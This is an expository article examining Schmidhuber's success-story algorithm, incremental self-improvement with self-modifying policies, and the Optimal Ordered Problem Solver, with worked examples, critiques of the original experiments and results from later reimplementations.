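While the learner searched for goal 6, time passed and little new reward came in. To see how this affects the stack, suppose the reward in the example with tags at 100, 200 and 300 had stopped at time 300. If SSA checked at time 350, the reward rate would be 0.2 both since time 200 and since time 100. SSA requires the newer rate to be higher, so it would undo all changes made after 200. If it checked at time 600, the rate would be 0.1 both since time 100 and since the start, and SSA would undo everything.

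When rewards stop coming, SSA therefore undoes the newest changes first, and older ones only if the lack of reward continues. In the labyrinth, SSA undid some of the recent changes before the learner had found goal 6. This made jumps more likely again, and the learner found the new program sooner.

SSA could not identify which line of the program was at fault. Each ALS update had also made the first three lines more likely, and goal 6 needs those lines, so undoing an update also undid the helpful part. The learner still benefited overall because the stack held older changes and the jump had been the main obstacle.

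### What the guarantee is worth

The success-story criterion concerns past reward. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that SSA cannot guarantee that reward will rise in every period or that the learner will reach the best possible policy, and that they can't say how fast a learner will improve. A learner that never changes its policy also satisfies the criterion, since it has no changes to justify. In an environment where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, making no changes is the only way to satisfy the criterion.

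They reply that a learner can avoid this trivial case if no instruction's probability ever falls to zero. It will then occasionally try changes and keep those that meet the criterion. They write that "it cannot help getting better". The claim assumes that the learner's instructions allow a change that brings a lasting rise in reward, and that SSA can detect such a change, which is harder.

SSA has only one measurement for each change, so it can undo a good change or keep a useless one by chance. Suppose a learner has a 10 per cent chance of earning a unit of reward at each step, and collects 10 units in its first 100 steps. It then makes a change that raises the chance to 12 per cent. If SSA checks after another 100 steps, the learner needs at least 11 new units to keep the change. It will fall short about a third of the time, and SSA will undo a real improvement. A change that had no effect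 would still pass about 42 per cent of the time.

One remedy is to wait longer before checking. With the same average reward rates over 1,000 steps before the change and 1,000 steps after it, the risk of losing the improvement is much smaller. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, writes that the learner learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. This can work only if the policy controls when checks happen. It does in incremental self-improvement, where the policy can modify itself, but in the labyrinth SSA ran after every search. SSA also has no explicit measure of reliability, such as a margin of error.

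Schmidhuber and colleagues point out that the algorithm re-evaluates every surviving change at each later check. This is the main reply to the problem of chance, because a change that passed by luck may fail once the learner has more data.

This reply is only partly convincing, because new data affect only one side of the comparison. If the rate since a tag is higher than the rate since the tag below it, then it is also higher than the rate between the two tags, and that earlier rate is fixed. Suppose the learner had a 10 per cent chance of a unit at each step but was unlucky and collected only 7 units in its first 100 steps. A total that low or lower occurs about one time in five. If the learner then makes a useless change, its reward rate will settle near 0.10, well above 0.07, and the change will probably survive for good. A change that lowered the true rate from 0.10 to 0.09 would probably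 survive too.

Early changes benefit most from this effect, since a learner usually does worst before it has learned anything. In the 1994 experiments, SSA rarely went back further than the ten most recent sequences of changes it had kept. Once the stack had 120 entries, the oldest 100 seemed extremely safe. Schmidhuber took this as support for a stack of limited size that overwrites its oldest entries. But old changes would also be safe if they had merely followed a period of low reward, so their survival is weak evidence that they were useful.

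Schmidhuber accepted that SSA may keep a useless or harmful change when later changes more than make up for it. The learner can still reverse such a change by making a new one, but it has no particular reason to, because the record does not show which change was bad.

A test of SSA by other researchers found signs of both problems. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) used SSA in learners that had to find their way through 20 randomly generated mazes, with lifetimes of 5 million steps in the easy mazes and 80 million in the difficult ones. At the end, the stack contained an unusually large number of recent changes, which SSA had tested only a few times. It had not yet removed the ones that would fail in the long run. A designer who takes the learner's policy at an arbitrary moment will therefore get some changes with very little evidence behind them.

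One learner in this test could add nodes and connections to a neural network. Its successful runs usually produced large networks, but one network with only 34 neurons did exceptionally well. According to the paper, this is because SSA judges a whole sequence of changes at once, so it keeps several slightly harmful changes if the sequence also contains one very good one. The stack can in principle grow without limit, but in the labyrinth it ended with only about 60 entries.

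SSA also cannot distinguish a drop in reward caused by a bad change from one caused by a harder task. If the task changes, SSA will tend to undo the learner's changes in reverse order until the policy contains only what helps with both the old task and the new one. Schmidhuber argued in 1994 that a learner without further knowledge has no better option. Undoing these changes is reasonable if the old task never returns, but if it does, the learner may have to relearn what SSA removed.

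Finally, SSA can restore only the policy. If a change makes a robot drive into a ditch, the next check will restore the old policy, but the robot will still be in the ditch.

### A small reimplementation from 2026

*ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, an informal reimplementation from 2026, compares SSA directly with starting afresh. The maze is a 5 by 5 grid with four blocked fields. The agent always starts in the centre and has to learn to reach each of the four corners in turn, practising each task for 200 episodes of at most 60 steps. It perceives only which of the four neighbouring fields are blocked, and it has one bit of memory.

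The program compares three learners. One keeps its policy from task to task and uses SSA, one keeps its policy but doesn't use SSA, and one starts each task with a new random policy. The table shows how often each learner reached the goal in the last fifth of each task's episodes, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Task | With SSA | Without SSA | Starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| First corner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
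| Second corner | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Third corner | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fourth corner | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

SSA reduced the harm from habits from earlier tasks on the second and fourth tasks, but did slightly worse than no SSA on the third. The learner that started afresh on each task solved all of them, so carrying nothing over would have been best on this sequence.

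Individual runs could be misleading. In the run the page presents first, the learner with SSA solved the third task in every measured episode, and the learner without SSA never solved it. Averaged over ten seeds, the learner without SSA did better.

The reimplementation replaces the original's Levin search with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes rewarded actions more likely. REINFORCE makes a small change to the policy after every five episodes. The reimplementation also makes SSA wait at least 200 steps before testing a change. Without this delay, SSA emptied most of the stack because the first few episodes of a new task brought so little reward. The programmer chose the delay, so the reimplementation does not show that a learner could find a suitable waiting time for itself.

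The learner also had little to transfer between tasks. The four corners lie in different directions and each is easy to learn from scratch, whereas in the 1997 labyrinth the programs for later goals shared lines with those for earlier ones. The learner that started afresh had an advantage over the other two, because the program reset its policy exactly when the task changed.

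## Incremental self-improvement: a policy that rewrites itself

Incremental self-improvement (IS) makes the learning procedure part of the policy, so the learner can change how it learns, whereas ALS cannot change its learning procedure, Adapt. An IS learner draws instructions at random according to its policy, and one of these instructions changes the policy's probabilities, including the probability of drawing that same instruction again. SSA then filters the changes. A policy that can change itself in this way is called a *self-modifying policy*.

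Schmidhuber introduced IS in 1994. Schmidhuber and colleagues used a simpler version in 1997, which is easier to follow.

### Seven instructions and fifty program cells

The learner has two kinds of memory. Seven *work cells* hold the numbers it calculates with, including the inputs and the answer. Fifty *program cells* hold the program, written in whole numbers from 0 to 6. Each program cell has its own probability distribution over these seven numbers, and the fifty distributions together form the policy. Each number starts with a probability of 1/7 in every program cell.

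An *instruction pointer* marks the learner's current cell in the program. The learner draws a number for that cell to select an instruction, then draws numbers for the next three cells to serve as the instruction's arguments. It carries out the instruction and moves the pointer forward four cells. It draws new numbers on every pass, so its program varies until some of the probabilities come close to one.

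| Number | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Add(a, b, c) | Adds the contents of work cells a and b and writes the sum into c |
| 1 | Sub(a, b, c) | Subtracts b from a in the same way |
| 2 | Mul(a, b, c) | Multiplies a by b in the same way |
| 3 | Mov(a, b) | Copies the contents of work cell a into b |
| 4 | JumpHome | Returns the pointer to program cell 0 |
| 5 | IncProb(a, b, c) | Raises the probability of the number c in program cell 7a + b |
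| 6 | EndSelfMod(a) | Ends a series of changes and postpones their evaluation |

### One self-modification, step by step

Suppose the learner has just started and the pointer is at cell 0. The learner draws 5, 1, 1 and 2, which means IncProb(1, 1, 2). The first two arguments give the address of a program cell, which is 7 × 1 + 1 = 8. The learner saves the old distribution of cell 8 on SSA's stack and raises the probability of the number 2 in that cell by 15 per cent, from 0.143 to 0.164. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one, which leaves the number 2 at 0.161 and each of the other six numbers at 0.140.

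The pointer moves to cell 4, where the learner draws a 6, which stands for EndSelfMod. IncProb then has no effect until the learner has received a certain number of rewards. Meanwhile, whenever the pointer reaches cell 8, the learner is slightly more likely than before to draw a 2 and multiply. After the last of these rewards, SSA either keeps the change or restores the old distribution.

About 50 such changes would raise the probability of the number 2 from 0.143 to 0.994. That is the maximum, because IncProb keeps the probability of each of the other six numbers at 0.001 or more. The learner therefore always has some chance of trying any instruction, including IncProb.

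### No fixed line between learning and learning to learn

IncProb can also raise its own probability. For example, IncProb(0, 4, 5) raises the probability of the number 5 in cell 4, so the learner will modify itself more often when the pointer is at that cell.

Some changes affect both how the learner solves its task and how it learns. IncProb(0, 1, 1) raises the probability of the number 1 in cell 1, which holds the first argument of the instruction in cell 0. If that instruction is Add, the learner is more likely to use the contents of work cell 1 in its sum. If it is IncProb, the learner is more likely to alter program cells 7 to 13.

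In 1987, Schmidhuber had proposed a growing hierarchy in which the programs at each level modified the programs one level below. In IS, a single policy performs the functions of all the levels, and Schmidhuber does not explicitly distinguish between learning, learning to learn and other kinds of computation.

In the 1997 version, the policy cannot alter the 15 per cent step, the probability floor, the way the learner draws instructions, or SSA. The 1994 version gave the policy more control. It had separate instructions to raise and lower probabilities by an amount the learner could choose, and a third to read the current probabilities.

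### Postponing the evaluation

Schmidhuber gives two reasons for letting the policy decide when a series of changes ends. Rewards may come long after the actions that earned them, so a change that brings no immediate reward may still be good. Two changes may also help together even if each does harm alone, and a check between them would remove the first before the learner could make the second. The time spent waiting counts towards the reward rate, so waiting lowers the rate unless it brings enough reward.

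In the 1997 version, the wait before SSA runs depends on rewards, not on time. If a bad series of changes cuts off reward, SSA does not run and IncProb stays disabled, so the learner can neither undo the changes nor make new ones until it finds enough rewards by chance. The probability floor ensures that it can still try the necessary instructions, but this may take a long time.

### Learning five functions

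Schmidhuber and colleagues tested IS on five functions of increasing difficulty:

1. x + y
2. x + y − z
3. (x + y − z)²
4. (x + y − z)⁴
5. (x + y − z)⁸

In each trial, the environment put random values of x, y and z into work cells 0, 1 and 2. The learner received a reward of 1 when the number in work cell 6 was within 0.0001 of the right answer. SSA ran after every fifth reward following the end of a series of changes. The policy therefore controlled when a series ended, but not how many rewards had to follow before SSA ran.

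The tasks became harder as the learner improved. At first, every trial used the first function. Whenever reward had accelerated by more than a set amount over the last two trials, the share of the second function rose by one percentage point. When it reached 100 per cent, the third function began to replace the second in the same way, and so on up to the fifth.

After about 100 million trials, or 940 million instructions, the learner could compute the fifth function almost perfectly. Its most probable program was:

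1. Sub(2, 1, 6): write z − y into cell 6.
2. Sub(0, 6, 6): subtract this from x, which gives x + y − z.
3. Mul(6, 6, 6): square the result.
4. Mul(6, 6, 6): square it again, which gives the fourth power.
5. Mul(6, 6, 6): square it again, which gives the eighth power.
6. JumpHome: start again.

These instructions and their arguments take up 21 program cells. In 15 of these cells, the right number had reached the maximum probability of 0.994. Multiplying the published probabilities shows that the learner would draw all five arithmetic instructions correctly on about 73 per cent of passes.

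The learner made about 500,000 changes to its policy during its life, and only about 200 were still on the stack at the end. The number of entries rose and fell over that time. Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute this to the changing tasks, saying that SSA removed changes that suited only earlier functions and kept those that were still useful.

The figure of 200 is hard to reconcile with the final probabilities, because at 15 per cent per change it would take more than 900 changes to bring the 21 cells from 1/7 to their final values. Both can be correct only if one stack entry can cover several changes to the same cell.

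### How much of the speed-up came from the tasks

Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials to find a solution to the fifth function, a billion times as many as IS needed. Their estimate matches the number of ways to fill 20 program cells with seven possible numbers, 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶.

That estimate appears to count only one correct program, but there are many. A program can store intermediate results in different work cells, or add and subtract in a different order. It can also calculate z − x − y instead of x + y − z, since the eighth power removes the sign. In total, 24,696 programs of five instructions compute the function, so random search would find one about once in 3 × 10¹² attempts. By this count, IS was still about 30,000 times faster than random search.

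Much of it could come from the order of the tasks. The first function takes one instruction, and each later function can be solved by adding one more instruction to the previous solution. An instruction has four cells, which can be filled in 2,401 ways. A simple program that kept each solution and tried random additions would therefore need at most about 12,000 attempts on average to solve all five functions.

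Such a program would have a great advantage over IS, because its designer would have built in the strategy of keeping old solutions and extending them. IS had to learn this strategy, and it didn't simply extend its first solution. Its final program begins with z − y, which doesn't help compute x + y. Still, the sequence of tasks turns one very hard search into five easy ones, so comparing IS with random search on the last function alone is a poor measure of the value of self-modification.

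A better comparison would use a fixed improver, which always proposes changes in the same way. For example, it could raise the probability of a random number in a random cell at regular intervals. If this learner had the same tasks and SSA as IS, any advantage of IS would have to come from IS changing how it modifies itself. Schmidhuber and colleagues report no such comparison, although researchers have since made similar ones with coding agents.

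In some of the 1994 experiments, Schmidhuber disabled self-modification for comparison. In one task, the learner had to write the correct number into each of 30 variables, and every 1,000 steps it received one unit of reward for each correct variable. It averaged 1.41 units without self-modification, but about 23.7 by the end of a billion steps with it. In a small maze, the average trip to the goal took 12,637 steps without self-modification, but with it the average fell to 79.7 steps by the end.

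These differences are large, but self-modification was the learner's only way to change its policy. The runs without it therefore involved no learning at all, so the comparison doesn't show whether a self-modifying policy learns better than a fixed learning rule.

### Did the learner improve its own learning?

In the function-learning experiment, the learner began to use IncProb much more often soon after the start and much less often towards the end. Schmidhuber and colleagues suggest that it found frequent self-modification useful at first and later learned that there was little left to learn. They also say it is hard to tell how far the learner used self-modification to improve self-modification, and that the plot of IncProb gives only a vague idea of this.

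A simpler explanation for the decline is that as the correct instructions became more probable, all the others, including IncProb, became less probable. In the first four lines of the final program, the correct instruction had a probability of 0.994, which left IncProb at the minimum of 0.001. IncProb would have become rare there even if no change had targeted it. The early rise is better evidence because it required IncProb's probability to increase, but chance could also have contributed.

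The 1994 experiments provide more direct evidence. When Schmidhuber examined the stack in the variable-writing task, it had 167 entries. Five of them had changed the probability of the instruction that raises probabilities, all in the same program cell, and eight had changed the probability of EndSelfMod in various cells. SSA had thus kept some changes to the learning process itself, although the fact that SSA keeps a change doesn't prove that the change helped.

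Progress in these experiments came in bursts. In the variable-writing task, the learner first got 21 variables right after about 109 million steps. It didn't beat this record for almost another 100 million steps, and then went from 21 to 26 within 20 million. Schmidhuber interprets such bursts as useful shifts of inductive bias that make further improvements easier to find. This seems plausible, but a lucky change to the way the learner solves the task could also cause a burst without improving the way it learns.

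### Two agents, two keys and two doors

Other experiments did not depend on a graded series of tasks. In one of them, two IS learners shared an environment of 600 by 500 pixels with obstacles. To reach the goal, they had to cooperate:

1. Agent A finds key A and uses it to open door A for agent B.
2. Agent B goes through door A and finds key B.
3. Agent B opens door B, which clears the way to the goal.
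4. Either agent reaches the goal.

The agent that touched the goal received 5 units of reward and the other received 3. Earlier steps earned no reward. Each agent could see at most 50 pixels ahead, and only when it executed an instruction to look for something specific, such as an obstacle or its own key.

At first, the agents reached the goal about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. Within 130,000 trials, or a billion cycles, the average trial length fell by a factor of 60 (mean of four runs). Schmidhuber and colleagues report that several variants of Q-learning could not solve the task.

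This result is stronger evidence for IS than the function-learning experiment, because the designers did not lead the agents through easier versions first. They did, however, provide useful instructions, such as turning relative to the key, the door or the goal. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* criticises such instructions for assuming that the designer knows in advance which objects will appear. The experiment also lacks a fixed improver for comparison. Because each agent's reward depended on the other's behaviour, SSA could credit one agent's useless change with the other's progress.

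In another experiment, three IS learners chased one another. Each received 1 unit for catching its prey and lost 1 unit when its own pursuer caught it. All three stacks tended to grow, which Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute to better and better strategies for pursuit and evasion.

Growing stacks are weak evidence that the agents are playing better. The three agents' reward rates over any given period add up to zero, so they cannot all rise together. But SSA compares each agent only with its own past, and the agents' checkpoints fall at different times. An agent can therefore satisfy the success-story criterion if it did badly before its checkpoints, and all three can do this even if none is playing better overall.

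### A later test against deep reinforcement learning

In 2019, *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* compared IS with a deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN). A DRQN is a neural network that estimates the value of each action from a sequence of recent percepts. It learns by a fixed rule, repeatedly training on samples of its stored experience.

The mazes measured 13 by 13 fields. The learner could perceive only whether each of the four neighbouring fields was free, and it received 1 unit of reward each time it reached the goal. It then restarted from a position that was fixed in some runs and random in others. No time limit reset it if it wandered into a side room. In the hard mazes, the goal was 11 to 30 steps from the start.

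The researchers also tested two combinations. In one, the self-modifying policy could consult a small neural network and change its weights. In the other, the policy could hand control to a DRQN for a period it chose. It also set how often the DRQN made random moves and which situation would end the DRQN's turn.

The table shows the results for the hard mazes. Reward speed is the average over the whole lifetime, as a percentage of the best possible. The researchers recorded total reward every 10,000 steps, and the last two columns give the percentage of these intervals in which the learner received no reward.

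| Learner | Reward speed, fixed start | Reward speed, random start | No reward, fixed start | No reward, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-modifying policy | 2.3 | 2.1 | 4 | 5 |
| Self-modifying policy with small network | 6.9 | 5.4 | 2 | 3 |
| DRQN | 30.4 | 29.5 | 20 | 24 |
| Self-modifying policy with DRQN | 31.0 | 36.1 | 5 | 3 |

The plain self-modifying policy did only about twice as well as random moves. By the end of the runs, its reward speed was about 2 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for the DRQN. It had learned little more than to prefer one direction. It found good changes early and then stopped improving. If it had been getting better at modifying itself, its progress should have continued or sped up.

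Extra instructions for self-modification did not help much. The researchers had added copies of the instructions that raise and lower probabilities, so that these made up 22 of the policy's 39 instructions. Without the copies, its reward speed in the hard mazes was 2.3 per cent with a fixed start and 1.8 per cent with a random one, almost the same as with them.

The comparison favours the DRQN in one respect, because it counted only moves as time, whereas the original version of IS also counted computation time. A run in a hard maze took 20 to 60 hours for most of the self-modifying policies without a DRQN, and 40 to 50 days for the DRQN alone. But the plain policy also did worse in the easy mazes, with a reward speed of about 30 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for the DRQN.

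The combination with a DRQN had the highest average reward speed in the hard mazes, but its lead over the DRQN alone was not statistically significant. It got stuck less often, and this difference was significant for random starts but not for fixed ones. In the easy mazes, the DRQN alone did slightly better.

The combination got stuck less often because the policy could bypass the network where it was unreliable. In some mazes, the DRQN alone spent long periods in side rooms and filled its memory with experiences of little use for training. Early and midway through its life, the combined learner used the network for 70 to 90 per cent of its moves near the goal, but only 20 to 60 per cent in misleading corridors. Otherwise it relied on the policy's simpler way of choosing a direction. This helped it escape and gave the network better experiences to learn from.

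Most of the combined learner's ability to navigate still came from a fixed learning rule. The policy could decide when to train the network and on how many experiences, but it could not change the training method, and SSA did not undo the training. The experiment therefore suggests that a self-modifying policy can manage a powerful learning method well, but it provides little support for the original hope that such a policy could build one from simple instructions.

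*Reinforcement learning with limited prior knowledge in long-term environments* (Bossens, 2020), a doctoral thesis that includes these maze experiments, also studies learners that face different tasks in sequence. In that setting, SSA cannot distinguish a bad policy change from a change of task, so the learner can lose skills it will need again. The thesis develops a version called Lifelong SSA and reports that correcting for the tasks' different reward functions helps avoid forgetting.

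## The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver: reusing stored solutions

The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) keeps every successful program in storage that it cannot alter, so it retains old skills when the task changes. It works through a series of tasks in a given order, and new programs can call the stored ones or copy and edit them. Schmidhuber introduced OOPS in 2002 and published the fullest account in 2004. He based it on Levin search and designed it to avoid the harmful bias shifts of ALS.

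### Extending the last solver or starting afresh

OOPS builds a program one instruction at a time and runs each instruction as soon as it is chosen. It chooses another only when execution reaches the end of the program so far. Even a short program can take a long time to get there, because an instruction may start a loop or call other code.

One instruction runs a stored program directly. Another copies a stored program into working memory, where further instructions can insert or delete parts and run the result without changing the original.

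In the basic version, OOPS looks for a single program that solves all the tasks so far. For each new task, it proceeds as follows:

1. Set a time budget T to a small number of steps.
2. Spend up to half of T on the most recent solver and its possible extensions, testing them only on the new task.
3. Spend up to half of T on fresh programs, testing them on all the tasks so far.
4. If neither search succeeds, double T and go back to step 2.
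5. When a program succeeds, add it to the permanent storage and go on to the next task.

Extensions of the latest solver do not need testing on the old tasks. Suppose the solver handles tasks 1 to 5. It finishes each one without needing any instruction beyond its end, so code added there would never run on those tasks. An extension that solves task 6 therefore solves all six.

Fresh programs have no such guarantee, but they let OOPS abandon a clumsy solver that has become hard to extend. If the user needs a solution only to the newest task, OOPS can skip the old tasks in step 3 as well.

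### Backtracking through program space

Many programs begin with the same instructions. OOPS runs a shared beginning, or *prefix*, once and then tries the possible continuations one after another.

Suppose there are ten equally likely instructions and a search has a budget of 1,000,000 steps. A prefix of two instructions has a probability of 1/100, so it may run for up to 10,000 steps. If it reaches its end after 300 steps, OOPS adds a third instruction. The longer prefix has a probability of 1/1,000 and may run for up to 1,000 steps, including the 300 already used. If it fails or runs out of time, OOPS backtracks and tries a different third instruction.

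The failed attempt may have changed memory, so OOPS saves the old value of each memory cell before a program first changes it, and restores the saved values when it backtracks. Restoring them takes no longer than running the program did. OOPS must also be able to reset the task. A real robot arm, unlike a simulated one, may not return to its exact earlier position.

A prefix can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it. For example, it might look up which instructions a stored program used and make them more likely. OOPS then searches the continuations of this prefix with the new probabilities. When it goes back to try another prefix, it restores the old probabilities.

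Schmidhuber calls this *metasearching*, because OOPS searches for a better way to search. ALS changes its search by a fixed rule, but in OOPS the change is part of a program that competes with other programs, so it lasts only if that program solves the task.

### What bias-optimality guarantees

In *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, Schmidhuber (2002) calls a search *bias-optimal* if no program gets more run time than its probability times the total search time. If a solution has probability P and takes t steps to run and check, such a search finds it within t/P steps. A search is *n-bias-optimal* if it needs at most n times as long.

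By this definition, OOPS is 8-bias-optimal. Dividing its time between two searches, doubling the budget, and restoring memory can each slow it by a factor of 2. For a program with a probability of one in a million that runs for 1,000 steps, the ideal search would take up to a billion steps and OOPS up to eight billion. As with Levin search, an unlucky last doubling can add almost another factor of 2. Schmidhuber expects the factor to stay below 100 on ordinary computers, even with hardware overhead.

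This guarantee is relative to the initial bias, because it compares OOPS only with searches that start from the same probabilities. If every solution to a task is extremely unlikely under these probabilities, OOPS will be slow, and so will any other search that follows them. A different set of instructions could make the same task easy.

The guarantee still holds as more programs are stored because storing a program, unlike an ALS update, doesn't lower any probabilities. For example, a call to stored program number 5 fails until a fifth program is stored, but the probability of that call is the same before and after.

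OOPS wastes half of its search extending the latest solver if that solver is a poor starting point for the new task. It also cannot detect when it has found a program that will solve all future tasks, so it may spend up to three quarters of its later time searching for a faster one.

### From strings of symbols to the Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs, the first of which holds a stack of disks ordered by size. The player has to transfer the stack to the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,073,741,823 for 30 disks.

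A very short recursive procedure generates all these moves. To transfer n disks, it calls itself to transfer the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then calls itself again to transfer the n − 1 disks onto the largest. According to Schmidhuber, planning programs that searched through sequences of moves tended to fail beyond 15 disks, and earlier learning systems had reached at most five.

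OOPS could not solve the Towers of Hanoi for more than three disks in a week on an ordinary PC. Schmidhuber therefore first gave it an easier series of tasks to teach it something about recursion. It had to write n ones followed by n twos, for every n up to 30. It then moved on to the Towers of Hanoi, for every number of disks up to 30.

| Task | Total steps so far | Approximate time | Solution |
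|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols, n = 1 | 480,000 | Under a second | New program |
| Symbols, n = 2 | 10 million | 10 seconds | Extension |
| Symbols, n = 3 | 100 million | 1 minute | Extension |
| Symbols, n = 4 | 2.85 billion | Under an hour | Extension |
| Symbols, n = 5 | 3 billion | A few minutes later | Extension, now 26 instructions long |
| Symbols, n = 6 | 30.7 billion | 0.3 days | New program of five instructions |
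| Symbols, n = 7 to 30 | 30.7 billion | 20 milliseconds later | Same program |
| Hanoi, 1 disk | 30.7 billion | Under a millisecond later | One instruction |
| Hanoi, 2 disks | 260 billion | Over a day | New program of eight instructions |
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 541 billion | 3 days | New program of ten instructions |
| Hanoi, 4 to 30 disks | 679 billion | 4 days | Same program |

The extended program for the first five symbol tasks was clumsy and did not generalise. At n = 6, OOPS found a short recursive program faster than it could extend the old one:

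1. Start defining a procedure that stops if its input is 0 and otherwise lowers the input by one.
2. Write a 1.
3. Call the procedure itself.
4. Write a 2.
5. End the definition and run the procedure.

For n = 3, the procedure writes a 1, calls itself twice more, writing a 1 each time, and then writes a 2 as each of the three calls finishes. It works for any n, so OOPS solved the remaining symbol tasks almost at once.

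The ten-instruction program for the Towers of Hanoi is also general:

1. Put the number 3 into memory.
2. Subtract 1, which gives 2.
3. Raise the probability of every instruction in stored program number 2.
4. Start defining a procedure, as in the symbol program.
5. Exchange the spare and target pegs for the next call.
6. Call the procedure itself.
7. Move a disk.
8. Exchange the source and spare pegs for the next call.
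9. Call the procedure itself.
10. End the definition and run the procedure.

Once OOPS had this program, it needed no further search. It spent almost all of the fourth day carrying out the moves. The 30-disk puzzle alone took 33 billion steps, about 5 per cent of the total for all 60 tasks.

### Where the thousandfold speed-up came from

Stored program number 2 was the recursive symbol program. The Hanoi program only makes the symbol program's instructions more likely, including the three that start, call and end a recursive procedure. It does not call the symbol program itself, since writing ones and twos would not help to move disks.

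The solver's language had 73 instructions, each with an initial weight of 1, and an instruction's probability was its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Boosting an instruction added 73 to its weight. Before the Hanoi tasks, Schmidhuber boosted six instructions by hand. Three of them produced the code numbers of the Hanoi instructions. Of the other three, one doubled a number, one subtracted 1, and one boosted the instructions of a stored program. This gave each of the six a probability of 74/511, or about 0.145, and each of the remaining instructions a probability of 1/511, or about 0.002.

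The first three instructions of the Hanoi program were all among the six, so this prefix had a probability of about 0.003. It raised the probability of each of the three recursion instructions from 0.002 to 0.084 and lowered that of the instructions for pegs and disks from 0.145 to 0.084. Together, these changes made the remaining seven instructions about 690,000 times as likely as before. But OOPS also had to find the prefix, which reduced the gain by a factor of about 330, to a net factor of about 2,100.

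Schmidhuber estimates that the symbol tasks sped up the search by a factor of about 1,000, and that without them it would have taken several years instead of a few days. He had to calculate these figures because the run without the symbol tasks stopped after a week.

The hand-set boosts were essential to this result. The table below gives the probability of the Hanoi program with and without them. Schmidhuber reports three of the figures, and the fourth, for the prefix without hand-set boosts, follows from the same formula.

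| | Seven-instruction procedure alone | Procedure with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Without hand-set boosts | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| With hand-set boosts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Without the hand-set boosts, the prefix would have been so unlikely that using it would have made the search thousands of times slower. A shorter prefix could have put the number 2 into memory directly, but even that would have made the solution about 50 times less likely than the procedure alone. The boosts would not have helped without the stored program either, because they halved the probability of the procedure alone. OOPS learned something useful from the symbol tasks, but this sped up the search only because Schmidhuber had made the boosting instruction likely in advance.

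The designer also supplied most of the recursion. The instruction that starts a procedure already contains the test for zero and the step that lowers the input. The three recursion instructions are small programs that Schmidhuber wrote by hand, and without them the seven-instruction procedure would take about 40 basic instructions. OOPS had to find the instructions between the start and the end of the procedure.

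Removing unnecessary instructions would have helped even more than learning did, but the language would no longer have been universal. Schmidhuber calculates that in a language with only the instructions the procedure needs, the procedure's probability would have been about one in a million. That is roughly 13,000 times the probability that OOPS achieved with the help of the symbol tasks.

cybertronai's *oops-towers-of-hanoi*, an informal reimplementation from 2026, uses a language of this kind. It has only four instructions: move a disk, exchange the target and spare pegs, exchange the source and spare pegs, and call the most recently stored program. After each call, the pegs automatically return to their earlier roles. The search found a six-instruction solver for three disks after 3,232 candidates, in about 12 milliseconds. The same six instructions work for any larger number of disks,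 because each solver calls the stored one for one disk fewer.

This version shows the benefit of calling stored code, unlike the original experiment, in which no solution made such calls. Its language has only 4,096 programs of six instructions, but about a billion of 15 instructions, the length of the shortest solution for three disks without calls. (cybertronai estimates 21 instructions, which is more than necessary.) The reimplementation leaves out the extension of old programs and the division of time between two searches, so it does not test the guarantee.

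### Limits of stored solutions

OOPS depends on someone to provide the tasks in a helpful order. If it has only one hard task, it does not invent easier ones to solve first, and it stores nothing until it has solved the whole task. Solving a bad sequence of tasks can take longer than solving the final task alone. In the experiment, Schmidhuber chose the symbol tasks because he expected recursion to be useful for the Towers of Hanoi.

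OOPS also doesn't predict future tasks. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent that may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial n, the left box contains 100n francs and the right box 2ⁿ. The left box contains more in each of the first nine trials, but in the tenth it contains 1,000 francs and the right one 1,024. A search for the policy that would have done best so far chooses the left box again, whereas a learner that had worked out the pattern would switch.

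Some stored code will never be useful again. For example, the 26-instruction program for the first five symbol tasks stayed in storage even after OOPS found a much better one. As the storage grows, useful parts become harder to find and refer to. In the experiment, a single instruction could produce any number from 0 to 5, but referring to stored program 11 required several instructions to calculate its number. Schmidhuber therefore expects many later programs to contain mainly knowledge about how to use earlier ones.

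The most basic limit is that search time grows exponentially with the amount of new code a task requires. If all 73 instructions are equally likely, each additional instruction multiplies the search time by 73. Stored programs help only if they make the new part short or probable.

Faster computers help only a little. Schmidhuber considers a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limit of speed. It might find a new 200-bit program in a minute, even if the program runs for 10²⁰ steps, but a 300-bit program of the same kind would remain out of reach for centuries. In the 73-instruction language, 200 bits correspond to about 32 equally likely instructions and 300 bits to about 48.

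### Permanent storage compared with undoing

OOPS never removes a stored program because it can check directly whether the program solves a task, and the answer will not change later. SSA has to rely on noisy reward rates, so it may later undo a change it has kept.

A useless entry also does less harm in OOPS than in SSA. A stored program does nothing until another program uses it, so its main drawback is that it makes the storage larger, whereas a change that SSA has kept affects the learner's behaviour immediately.

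Permanent storage would be risky if OOPS could not verify its solutions. A program that had passed a test by luck would stay in storage, and OOPS would spend half its time extending it until a fresh program replaced it as the latest solver. SSA is better suited to a learner with a single life and uncertain rewards. For such settings, Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile and can use a variant of OOPS to search for the proof.

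## Levin tree search: learning a search policy from solved puzzles

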